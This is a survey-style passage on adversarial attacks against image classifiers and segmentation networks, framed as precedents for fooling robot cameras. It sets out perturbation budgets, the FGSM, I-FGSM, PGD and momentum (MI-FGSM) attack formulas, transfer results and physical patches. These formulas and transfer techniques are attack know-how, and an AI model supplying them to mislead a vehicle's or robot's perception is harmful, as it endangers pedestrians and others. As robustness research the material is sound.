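# Adversarial Patches and Attacks on Semantic Segmentation as Precedents for Attacks on Robot Perception

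## Adversarial examples, semantic segmentation and the attacker's options

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In computer vision, the alteration to an image may be noise too faint for a person to notice or a printed sticker that anyone can see. The idea is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) traces it to spammers who added characters to their messages to get past filters. Around 2017, researchers extended the attacks from classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, to semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel. In the same year, others showed that a patch printed on paper could fool a classifier in an ordinary room. Many robots and driverless cars act on camera images, so these results are obvious precedents when asking whether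 an attacker could mislead a robot through its camera.

### The smallest change that alters the output

A neural network for image classification turns pixel values into a probability for each class by way of a large set of stored numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they normally stay put. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took trained networks of this kind and posed a problem. Given an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, find the perturbation r of smallest length ‖r‖₂ such that

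f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r still between 0 and 1.

Here f is the label that the network assigns. The attack succeeds when the equation holds, the range condition ensures that x + r is still an image, and choosing the smallest r keeps it close to the original. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the researchers minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), where c determines how heavily a large perturbation is penalised, and searched for a value of c at which the label changed to l.

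Szegedy and colleagues, who gave adversarial examples their name, found one for every image they tried. On AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time under random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, but it was never right under adversarial noise with about a sixteenth of that spread. They described adversarial examples as pockets that random sampling around an image will rarely hit, so an attacker needs a directed search to find them.

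A loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from a given answer. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that answer, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The gradient of the loss lists, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. During training, the adjustable numbers are the weights, and the engineer changes them to lower the loss. An attacker runs the same computation but holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker then changes the pixels to raise the loss for the right answer or, to get a particular wrong answer, to lower the loss for that answer.

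The weights stay fixed because the attacker usually cannot modify them. In Yuan and colleagues' threat model, the adversary may know everything about the model but can tamper only with its input, after training. For example, someone who sticks a poster on a wall can change what a passing car's camera records but cannot edit the car's software.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes can be enough to fool a network. Suppose a single linear unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output moves by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. A colour image of 1024 by 512 pixels has 512 times as many values as one of 32 by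 32, so with the same m, the same shift would move the output 512 times as far. Real networks are only roughly linear, so the calculation gives an intuition for how they behave, not an exact rule.

### Budgets for noise, and area for patches

Most attack papers reverse the problem of Szegedy and colleagues. They fix how much the image may change and look for the most damaging change within that limit. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written epsilon or ε, and it depends on a norm, which measures the size of a change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the norms in common use. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so every pixel value may change by up to ε. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that have changed.

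The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 10 steps, which adds a faint haze, gives an L-infinity size of 10 and an L2 size of about 3,880. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives a size of 255 under both norms. The single-value change is therefore much larger by L-infinity but much smaller by L2.

Segmentation papers mostly use the L-infinity norm on the 0 to 255 scale. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) clip the pixel values after each adjustment so that each stays within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 250 anywhere from 242 to 255. Some authors divide pixel values by 255, so their papers give an ε of 8 as 8/255 or 0.031.

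Studies of "imperceptible noise" differ on how large a budget can be before people notice it. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested budgets from 0.25 to 32, put the threshold of visibility at about 4 and called the noise conspicuous at 32. Kurakin and colleagues used budgets up to 16, reasoning that people see such noise as slight if they see it at all. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive. Arnab and colleagues found errors in every model even at 0.25, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, and rounding would erase a change of a quarter step, so an attack that small is available only to someone who can feed numbers directly into the network.

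An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within a limited area. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced part of the image completely and left the rest unchanged. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image, and its L-infinity size can be the full 255. A defence that guarantees safety only up to ε = 8 therefore provides no guarantee against a patch.

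### Semantic segmentation and how to score it

A segmentation network returns a label map, which gives every pixel in the image a class such as road, car or person. Many of the networks that researchers attacked descend from the one in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014). Classifiers of the time ended in layers that discard spatial arrangement. Long and colleagues rewrote those layers as convolutions, filters that slide across the image and apply the same arithmetic at each position. The network then outputs a coarse grid of class scores instead of one set of scores for the whole image. Their conversion of AlexNet produces a 10 by 10 grid from a 500 by 500 image. Upsampling layers enlarge the grid to full size, and skip links add detail from earlier layers, which carry less information about what is in the image but locate edges better.

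A pixel's receptive field is the part of the input that can influence the output at that pixel. In the segmentation network that Long and colleagues built on the classifier VGG16, the receptive field was 404 pixels wide, most of the width of a typical test photograph. The label of one pixel can therefore depend on things some distance away in the image.

Attackers needed few new methods for segmentation networks. The training loss is the classification loss averaged over all pixels, and it has a gradient with respect to the image, just as a classifier's loss does.

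Most of the experiments use two datasets, Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. Pascal VOC grew out of an annual competition that ended in 2012. Its photographs come from Flickr, and its segmentation task has 20 object classes, including aeroplane, sofa and person, plus a background class. The public part of the 2012 edition has 2,913 segmented images, according to Everingham, Eslami and colleagues in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. Cityscapes shows streets from behind a windscreen. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded it in 50 cities, mostly German, from spring to autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators labelled 5,000 images finely, at more than an hour and a half per image, and 20,000 more coarsely. The benchmark scores 19 classes. Of the fine images, 2,975 are for training and 500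 for validation, and the organisers withhold the labels of the other 1,525. Attack papers therefore usually report results on the same 500 validation images, which were taken in fair weather.

The standard score for semantic segmentation is intersection over union, or IoU. For one class, it divides the number of pixels correctly labelled as that class by the number that belong to the class in the true map, the predicted map or both. Suppose 100 pixels truly show a person and the network labels 80 pixels as person, 60 of them correctly. The network has missed 40 pixels and wrongly included 20, so the union is 60 + 40 + 20 = 120 and the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. A simple count of correct pixels can hide these errors. If the image has 10,000 pixels and the network makes no other mistakes, 99.4% of them have the right label.

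Mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average of the per-class IoU scores, each computed over the pixels of the whole test set. The fully convolutional network reached 62.2% on Pascal VOC 2012, and 67.2% in the longer version by Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), also titled *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*. Cordts and colleagues scored roughly 10% on Cityscapes without using the test image, by giving every pixel position the label most common there in the training data. An attack that pushes a network below that level has made it less accurate than a guess made without seeing the image. Cordts and colleagues also point out that large objects dominate the score within each class, so a distant pedestrian can vanish from the segmentation map with hardly any effect on mIoU.

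In 2017 segmentation looked like a natural first stage of perception for robots and automated vehicles. Everingham and colleagues had named robot grasping as a task that needs an object's outline rather than just a box around it. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) listed automated driving, video surveillance and robotics as uses, and imagined an adversary who hides all pedestrians from an emergency braking system. The car industry remained interested in segmentation. Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), several of whom were at Volkswagen, noted in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* that cameras cost less than laser scanners and produce less data. Many newer robot policies go directly from camera images to actions, without a label map for a segmentation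 attack to corrupt.

### What the attacker can choose

Beyond the choice between noise and patch, an attack involves four decisions, and each is largely independent of the others.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has neither, but the term covers different levels of access. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a black-box attacker who can still observe the model's outputs. Brown and colleagues tested an attack with no access to the target, making a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. Such an attack relies on transferability, the degree to which an attack made on one model also fools another. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as realistic because an attacker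 who can query a model can train a substitute and attack that.

The attacker also picks a goal. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Untargeted attacks are easier but can produce uninteresting errors, and Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that confuses one breed of sled dog with another. The choice of target also affects the reported numbers, so Carlini and Wagner report results separately for the easiest wrong class, the hardest and a random one. In segmentation, a target is a whole label map, such as the network's own prediction with the pedestrian labels replaced. The replacement label matters when interpreting mIoU, because a person relabelled as rider and a person relabelled as road count as the same number of missed pixels, though only the road label is likely to be disastrous for a braking system.

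The attack of Szegedy and colleagues must be computed separately for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v, within a fixed budget, that changes the label of most images x drawn from a distribution. The probability that the predicted label f(x + v) differs from f(x) should be at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. With an L-infinity budget of 10, perturbations computed from 10,000 images changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other images, depending on the classifier. Universality is close to a requirement for physical attacks because, as Metzen and colleagues observe, whoever places a perturbation in a scene does not know in advance which image the camera will take. But universality is not sufficient for a physical attack. The universal noise that Metzen and colleagues computed covers every pixel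 of the frame, and they left the remaining conditions to later work.

The attacker's last decision is whether to attack digitally or physically. A digital attacker writes pixel values directly into the model's input. A physical attacker changes an object or surface, and the printer, lighting and lens then alter the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier, even though they had not adjusted the images for the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) follows the same procedure with perturbation budgets from 2 to 16, but reports that printing destroyed the plain digital noise and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. When the attack instead computed its loss from the photographed result, accuracy fell to zero in many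 cases. Differences in equipment and classifier may explain the disagreement. Either way, digital success is weak evidence that an attack will work in front of a camera unless the attacker has accounted for the camera.

The early papers made these choices in different combinations.

| Work | Knowledge of the model | Goal | Scope | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | White-box, then tried on other networks | Targeted | One image | Digital |
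| Kurakin and colleagues | White-box, with a black-box phone demonstration | Both | One image | Digital and printed |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | White-box, then tried on other networks | Untargeted | Universal | Digital |
| Metzen and colleagues | White-box | Targeted | Both | Digital |
| Arnab and colleagues | Mainly white-box | Both | One image | Digital |
| Brown and colleagues | White-box and black-box | Targeted | Universal | Digital and printed |

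An attacker who wants to mislead a robot through its camera will usually need an attack that is both physical and universal, and will often lack access to the model's weights. Of these six works, only that of Brown and colleagues comes close to this combination, and it targeted classifiers. The attacks in both segmentation papers were purely digital.

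## Gradient attacks and the use of momentum

An attacker who lacks the weights of a robot's vision network will usually craft the attack on a substitute network and rely on it transferring to the robot's. In 2017 most attacks transferred badly. Momentum, a technique already used to train neural networks, improved transfer considerably, and many later attacks build on it.

### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

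The attack of Szegedy and colleagues is named after the optimiser they used, L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates a function's curvature from its past gradients. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe the attack as slow. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so rounding the pixel values to whole steps can sometimes undo the perturbation.

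Carlini and Wagner also minimised a distance plus a loss, but they changed the loss. Their attack uses logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. For an altered image x′, let B be the logit of the target class and A the highest logit of any other class. The attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖ + c · max(A − B, −κ).

If the target class scores 5 and the leading class scores 8, the second term is 3c, and the optimiser can lower the total by closing the gap. Once the target leads by κ, the second term can fall no further, and the optimiser can lower the total only by shrinking the perturbation. So κ sets how confident the wrong answer must be, and c sets the weight of the second term relative to distance. Carlini and Wagner write x′ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjust w instead, which keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 because tanh always lies between −1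 and 1.

In both attacks, the size of the perturbation is a result of the search. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper, starts with a budget and spends all of it in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which the attack needs to compute only once. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Suppose an image has two pixel values, the gradient is (3, 1) and the budget ε is 2. FGSM adds (2, 2). If the loss were exactly linear, it would rise by 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8, the most that any change within the budget could achieve.

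The iterated form, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))).

The step size α is usually the budget divided by the number of steps, and clipping keeps the perturbation within the budget. A targeted attack uses the target label as y and subtracts the step. Some papers call the iterative attack the basic iterative method (BIM).

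Madry and colleagues' version of projected gradient descent (PGD) is I-FGSM started from a random point within the budget. Kurakin and colleagues call the random start a significant improvement but find the name PGD confusing, because optimisation researchers already used it for a more general method. The random start may help only in white-box attacks. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on models other than the ones used to make them, and PGD mostly did slightly worse than I-FGSM.

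### Strong attacks that did not transfer

By 2017 an attacker had to choose between a strong attack and one that transferred well to other models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) measured this trade-off using Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs. FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images, and ten steps of I-FGSM fooled it on all of them. The same FGSM images fooled Inception v4, a related network that was not used to make them, 28.2% of the time, while the I-FGSM images fooled it only 22.8% of the time.

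Dong and colleagues compare this with underfitting and overfitting in training. A single long step relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate with distance, so it is a weak attack even on the network used to compute it. FGSM's success against Inception v3 even declined once the perturbation budget became large. Many short steps follow that network's loss closely, including irregularities that other networks do not share, just as an overtrained model learns quirks of its training data.

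The pattern did not hold in two of the experiments' twelve pairings of a source model with a different, normally trained target, where I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM. But *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 ImageNet classifiers, also found that I-FGSM transferred better with fewer iterations.

### MI-FGSM, line by line

Dong and colleagues' answer was the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM. It starts from the original image x₀ = x and an empty running sum g₀ = 0, with the step size α = ε/T for T steps. Each step has three lines:

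1. Compute the gradient ∇J(xₜ, y) at the current image.
2. Update the running sum: gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁.
3. Move the image: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

The second line divides the gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. I-FGSM does not need this step because the sign function discards the gradient's scale. The momentum method adds gradients together before applying the sign function. Dong and colleagues had noticed that the gradients' scale varied from step to step, so without the division, one large gradient could dominate the sum.

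The decay factor μ controls how much earlier gradients count. With μ = 0, the running sum is the latest gradient, and the method reduces to I-FGSM. With μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago has an eighth of the weight of the current one. With μ = 1, all the gradients count equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that the attacks transferred best at around 1.

The third line is the same sign step as before. T steps of size ε/T add up to at most ε, so the attack stays within its budget without clipping, except to keep pixel values in their valid range.

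The two-value image shows how I-FGSM and MI-FGSM differ. Suppose the budget is 2, with two steps of size 1 and μ = 1. If the starting point is labelled (0, 0) and the gradient there is (3, 1), both methods step to (1, 1). Suppose the gradient at (1, 1) is (−1, 3). I-FGSM follows the signs of this gradient and moves by (−1, 1) to (0, 2), so its second step cancels its first in the first value. MI-FGSM divides each gradient by 4, the sum of its absolute entries, to get (0.75, 0.25) and (−0.25, 0.75). Their sum is (0.5, 1). Both entries are positive, so MI-FGSM moves by (1, 1) again and ends at (2, 2).

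Going by the gradient at (1, 1), I-FGSM's second step raises the source model's loss by about 1 + 3 = 4, while the second momentum step raises it by only about −1 + 3 = 2. One would want this smaller immediate gain from an attack that should not overfit the source model.

### Results on ImageNet

For the main tests, Dong and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly. They set the budget to 16, the number of iterations to 10 and μ to 1. The table gives the share of images misclassified when Inception v3 was the source.

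| Model tested | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the source) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet v2-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM (MI-FGSM) roughly doubled its transfer rate without weakening the attack on the source model. The number of iterations also mattered less, because MI-FGSM's success on other models stayed high between one and ten iterations, while I-FGSM's gradually declined.

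The last row concerns a defence based on adversarial training, in which engineers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Ensemble adversarial training also includes examples made on other models, which makes the network harder to fool with transferred attacks. Momentum alone had little effect on a network trained this way.

### Attacking several models at once

Dong and colleagues then attacked several models together, reasoning that a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to exploit a weakness that an unseen model shares. They averaged the models' logits,

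l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x), with weights that add up to 1,

and computed a single loss and a single gradient from the average. The attacker could instead average the models' probabilities or their losses. Logits worked better, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the finer detail they retain.

MI-FGSM fooled the held-out Inception v3 model 87.9% of the time when it attacked the averaged logits of the other three normally trained models. Averaging probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging losses gave 81.9%. Momentum attacks on any one of those three models had fooled Inception v3 between 53.6% and 69.8% of the time. The ensemble explains part of the improvement, because I-FGSM, which lacks momentum, reached 72.1% with the same averaged logits.

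The ensemble attack with momentum succeeded 23.3%, 37.6% and 40.3% of the time against the three adversarially trained networks, while I-FGSM succeeded between 9.9% and 18.7% of the time. The source models in each test were the six remaining networks, including the other two adversarially trained ones, so these figures apply to an attacker who already has models similar to the target.

Targeted attacks rarely transferred. Even with a perturbation budget of 48, which is three times the usual budget and makes the perturbation clearly visible, the momentum ensemble attack produced the chosen label on 11% to 18% of images for normally trained networks and on less than 1% for adversarially trained ones.

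### The NIPS 2017 competition

The method was tested independently the same year in a competition that Google Brain organised at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin and colleagues report that the final round had 91 entries in the untargeted attack track, 65 in the targeted attack track and 107 in the defence track. The organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 unpublished images. The attacks could not query the defences, and they had 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images and a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16.

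Dong and colleagues' team won both attack tracks. Their untargeted entry, MI-FGSM on an ensemble of eight networks, fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. The runner-up averaged 77.7%, and its lowest success rate against any single defence was 34.1%, much better than the winner's 13.6%.

The targeted entry scored 40.2%, against 20.0% for an iterated baseline. It used a different update rule, which divides the gradient by its standard deviation and rounds the running sum to whole numbers from −2 to 2. Some pixels can therefore change more than others, or not at all. The team had seen no transfer in its targeted tests, so it directly attacked several commonly used networks. The score probably reflects how many defenders had built on those public networks, so it is weak evidence that targeted attacks transfer to unfamiliar ones.

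### Why momentum helps

Dong and colleagues start from the idea that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted label changes. The boundaries still differ, and each network has odd regions where it makes its own errors. In such a region, the loss has what they call a poor local maximum, a peak on the attacked model that other models do not share. An attack that takes greedy steps gets stuck at these peaks, and a steadier direction helps it move past them.

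Their evidence is that momentum increased the cosine similarity between successive steps, which is 1 for two steps in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. This increase was almost certain, because a running sum changes more slowly than its latest term. In the worked example, the similarity between the two steps is 0 without momentum and 1 with it, even though there is no local maximum to escape from.

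They also mention that momentum may help transfer by increasing the perturbation's L2 norm, since steps that agree with each other add up. In the worked example, both results have an L-infinity norm of 2, but the I-FGSM result (0, 2) has an L2 norm of 2 and the momentum result (2, 2) has an L2 norm of about 2.83.

FGSM's results suggest that neither a steady direction nor a large perturbation is sufficient for MI-FGSM's level of transfer. FGSM takes only one step, so its direction never changes, and it moves every pixel value by the full budget, so its L2 length is as large as the budget allows. In the worked example it also ends at (2, 2). Yet it fooled Inception v4 only 28.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Under an L2 budget, the single-step attack uses the whole permitted length and reached 41.0% on Inception v4, while the momentum attack, which can be no longer, reached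 67.6%.

The effect of the decay factor is also evidence that steadiness is not the whole explanation. At μ = 2, the first of ten gradients has a weight of 512 in the final sum and the other nine have a combined weight of 511, so the attack comes close to repeating its first step. The attack's direction is very steady, but the attack transfers less well than at μ = 1.

Unlike FGSM, MI-FGSM combines gradients from several points. Averaging these gradients plausibly cancels some of the source model's peculiarities and keeps what is stable. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (2022) supports this explanation. Its spatial variant accumulates gradients from different regions of the image within each step, without using gradients from earlier steps. Adversarial examples made with this variant on Inception v3 fooled Inception-ResNet v2 53.8% of the time, compared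 with 47.9% for MI-FGSM and 21.9% for I-FGSM.

Momentum's lead over I-FGSM could still come partly from larger pixel changes, since I-FGSM's steps often cancel. AI-FGTM is a variant that replaces the sign step with a smoother one. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) reports that, combined with other techniques, it cut the typical pixel change by about a fifth (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.64 decibels instead of 26.81). In a later benchmark, AI-FGTM on its own averaged 36.3%, slightly below MI-FGSM at 38.3% and well above I-FGSM at 27.7%. The two results come from different set-ups, but they suggest that the size of the change is a minor factor.

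*Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) offers another explanation for why momentum helps attacks transfer to other networks. According to the paper, I-FGSM can reduce the source model's accuracy to zero while barely changing its internal features. Momentum keeps the change in those features larger, and a larger change is more likely to affect other networks.

Similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer either, because the source model also matters. If similar boundaries were the full explanation, attacks should work about equally well in both directions between two models. But *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found that examples made on the classifier VGG16 transferred very well to Inception v2, while those made on Inception v2 transferred poorly to VGG. Li and colleagues found large differences even among three source models with the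 same architecture but different training.

### Looking ahead and averaging more gradients

Later researchers mostly changed where the attack computes its gradient. NI-FGSM, named after Yurii Nesterov, first moves the image along the running sum to xₜ + αμgₜ and takes the gradient there. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) first tried moving the image along the previous gradient instead, then developed EMI-FGSM, which averages the gradients at 11 points spread along that line.

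Wang and colleagues used Inception v3 as the source model, with the 2017 settings, and measured success rates on Inception v4 of 44.5% for MI-FGSM, 51.9% for NI-FGSM, 60.2% for the look-ahead along the previous gradient and 72.7% for EMI-FGSM. The adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 was still hard to fool, with success rates of 6.5% for MI-FGSM and 10.9% for EMI-FGSM.

EMI-FGSM computes 11 gradients per step, compared with one for MI-FGSM. More steps would not have given MI-FGSM the same benefit, because momentum slows overfitting but does not prevent it. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) increased MI-FGSM's iterations from 10 to 300, using the classifier ResNet-50 as the source, and success on Inception v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%.

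Averaging gradients is a harder baseline to beat than taking extra steps, as variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) shows. At each step, VMI-FGSM samples 20 points around the current image and computes a correction, which is their average gradient minus the gradient at the image itself. It adds this correction to the gradient at the next step. The gradients at the two successive images nearly cancel, leaving roughly the neighbourhood average. Li and colleagues compared VMI-FGSM with a plain attack that averages the gradients of 20 noisy copies of the image. The plain attack did slightly better, and they concluded that VMI-FGSM probably worked because of the averaging.

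### Do the early gains hold?

The standard settings of 2017 favour momentum. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, generated adversarial examples on VGG16 and averaged their success rates over several classifiers, including two transformers. With ten iterations and the usual step size, I-FGSM reached 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6%. With the best settings for each attack, they reached 51.6% and 56.7%. The gap shrank from 19.5 points to 5.1, mostly because ten iterations are too many for I-FGSM.

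A real attacker would find it hard to make that adjustment. *SoK* (2023), a survey of pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks, points out that someone without access to the target cannot know in advance how many iterations are best. An attack that works well at most settings is therefore more useful than one that needs tuning. The survey also recommends comparing attacks by running time, since some newer ones need orders of magnitude more computation than the baselines they beat.

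Li and colleagues ran a broader comparison with ten source models, including vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and learn which squares to relate to each other. The budget was 8, half the usual one, and all the models classified the unaltered images correctly. I-FGSM lowered their average accuracy only to 91.6%, while the best combination of methods lowered it to 42.4%. That combination used momentum with a look-ahead along the previous gradient, and it randomly altered the image before each gradient computation by adding noise, dropping parts of the perturbation, resizing and shifting. Replacing the look-ahead variant with NI-FGSM or MI-FGSM changed the result by less than a tenth of a point. The random alterations seem to make the choice of momentum formula almost irrelevant. They average over many versions of the image, which patch attacks also do to survive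 changes of viewpoint.

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) removed momentum entirely from its own ensemble attacks and saw a significant drop in success. By then, the momentum-based MI-FGSM had become a standard component of new methods.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, with more than a hundred attacks run under common conditions. Most used ResNet-50 as the source model, a perturbation budget of 16 and 10 iterations. The published averages include ResNet-50 itself, which nearly every attack fools, so the table leaves it out and averages the other models by type. The last two rows are newer attacks. MEF searches for points where the loss is high across the surrounding neighbourhood, and OPS averages over many random transformations and perturbations.

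| Attack | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| I-FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 54.9% | 24.7% | 31.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| EMI-FGSM | 76.9% | 44.4% | 40.6% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

Momentum's advantage over I-FGSM holds on both convolutional networks and transformers. Its advantage over FGSM is much smaller than in 2017, only 4.4 points on the convolutional networks, and NI-FGSM adds little. Large gains come from attacks that use many gradients per step. MI-FGSM examples made on a single convolutional network fail against transformers more than three times out of four, so an attacker using the 2017 method would usually fail against a current architecture, while one using the best recent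 methods would usually succeed. The success rates against defended models are somewhat inflated because the benchmark counts every misclassified image, including any that the model would have got wrong without an attack.

Attacks made on an ensemble of models have transferred better than attacks made on a single model. When Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together, average success on the transformers was 54.4%, more than twice that of MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. Transformers may also be better source models, since Li and colleagues found that attacks made on a vision transformer transferred to convolutional networks more easily than the reverse.

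In the 2026 benchmark, several attacks published after VMI-FGSM do worse than it, which Wang and colleagues blame on comparisons with weak baselines. They also criticise studies that evaluate images without rounding their pixel values. Li and colleagues add that many tests skip the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier performs on its input. Restoring these steps raised average accuracy under an I-FGSM attack from 86.2% to 87.8%, a small gain for the defender.

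Stronger attacks are not necessarily more visible. Dong and colleagues observed that MI-FGSM could reach a given success rate with a smaller budget than FGSM or I-FGSM. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) later ran nine attack variants on a vision transformer with budgets from 2 to 32, and the attacks that transferred best also tended to be less visible at equal success rates.

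Targeted attacks have improved too, though their success against defences is uneven. L2T, the targeted attack with the highest average in the 2026 benchmark, learns which image transformations to apply at each step. When the attack was made on ResNet-50, it produced the chosen label on 41.5% to 93.6% of images, depending on the transformer model attacked. It succeeded on 86.8% of images against the denoiser that won the defence track in 2017, but on only 0.2% against the adversarially trained model. OPS was weaker on the transformer models, at 13.0% to 34.3%, but much more consistent against the five defences, at 36.3% to 70.0%.

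Most of these experiments also help the attacker by using a substitute model trained on the same dataset as the target. Li and colleagues note that nearly all transfer attacks do this. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the usual evaluations are not truly black-box, and proposes tests in which the attacker has no prior knowledge of the target. A commercial system with private training data comes closer to that situation. Zhang and colleagues used VGG16 as the source model and submitted 100 altered images to Google's online vision service digitally, not through a camera. Five attacks, four of them with momentum, had an average success rate of 23.6% with standard settings. Tuning added 11.6 points, and the researchers' further modifications added another 10.8.

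## Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker optimises to change a model's output. It is made for situations where the attacker cannot alter every pixel that a robot's camera records but can hold a printed sheet in front of the camera.

A patch replaces pixels, whereas noise adds to them. Let m be a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere. The attacked image is

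x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where x is the original image, p is the patch and ⊙ multiplies values pixel by pixel.

Covering part of a scene can itself cause errors, so a fair test compares the patch with a harmless one of the same size. In *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), such a control, a plain white square, left an object detector's predictions intact, while the adversarial patch suppressed them. A patch also differs from a disguise such as a mask or heavy make-up, which hides the features that identify a person and would often fool human observers too. A patch can lie beside an object and leave all its features in view, so people still recognise the object when the network does not.

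### Printed images, glasses, a turtle and a stop sign

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed adversarial images and measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after this process. With a perturbation budget of 16, this rate was 12.5% for FGSM, 40.4% for the iterated attack and 72.2% for an iterated attack aimed at the class the network considered least likely. Iterated attacks depend on finer adjustments, which a printer and camera are more likely to erase. In simulations, changes in brightness and contrast undid few attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterated ones. The photographs were an easy test because they were taken indoors with the camera pointing almost straight at the page.

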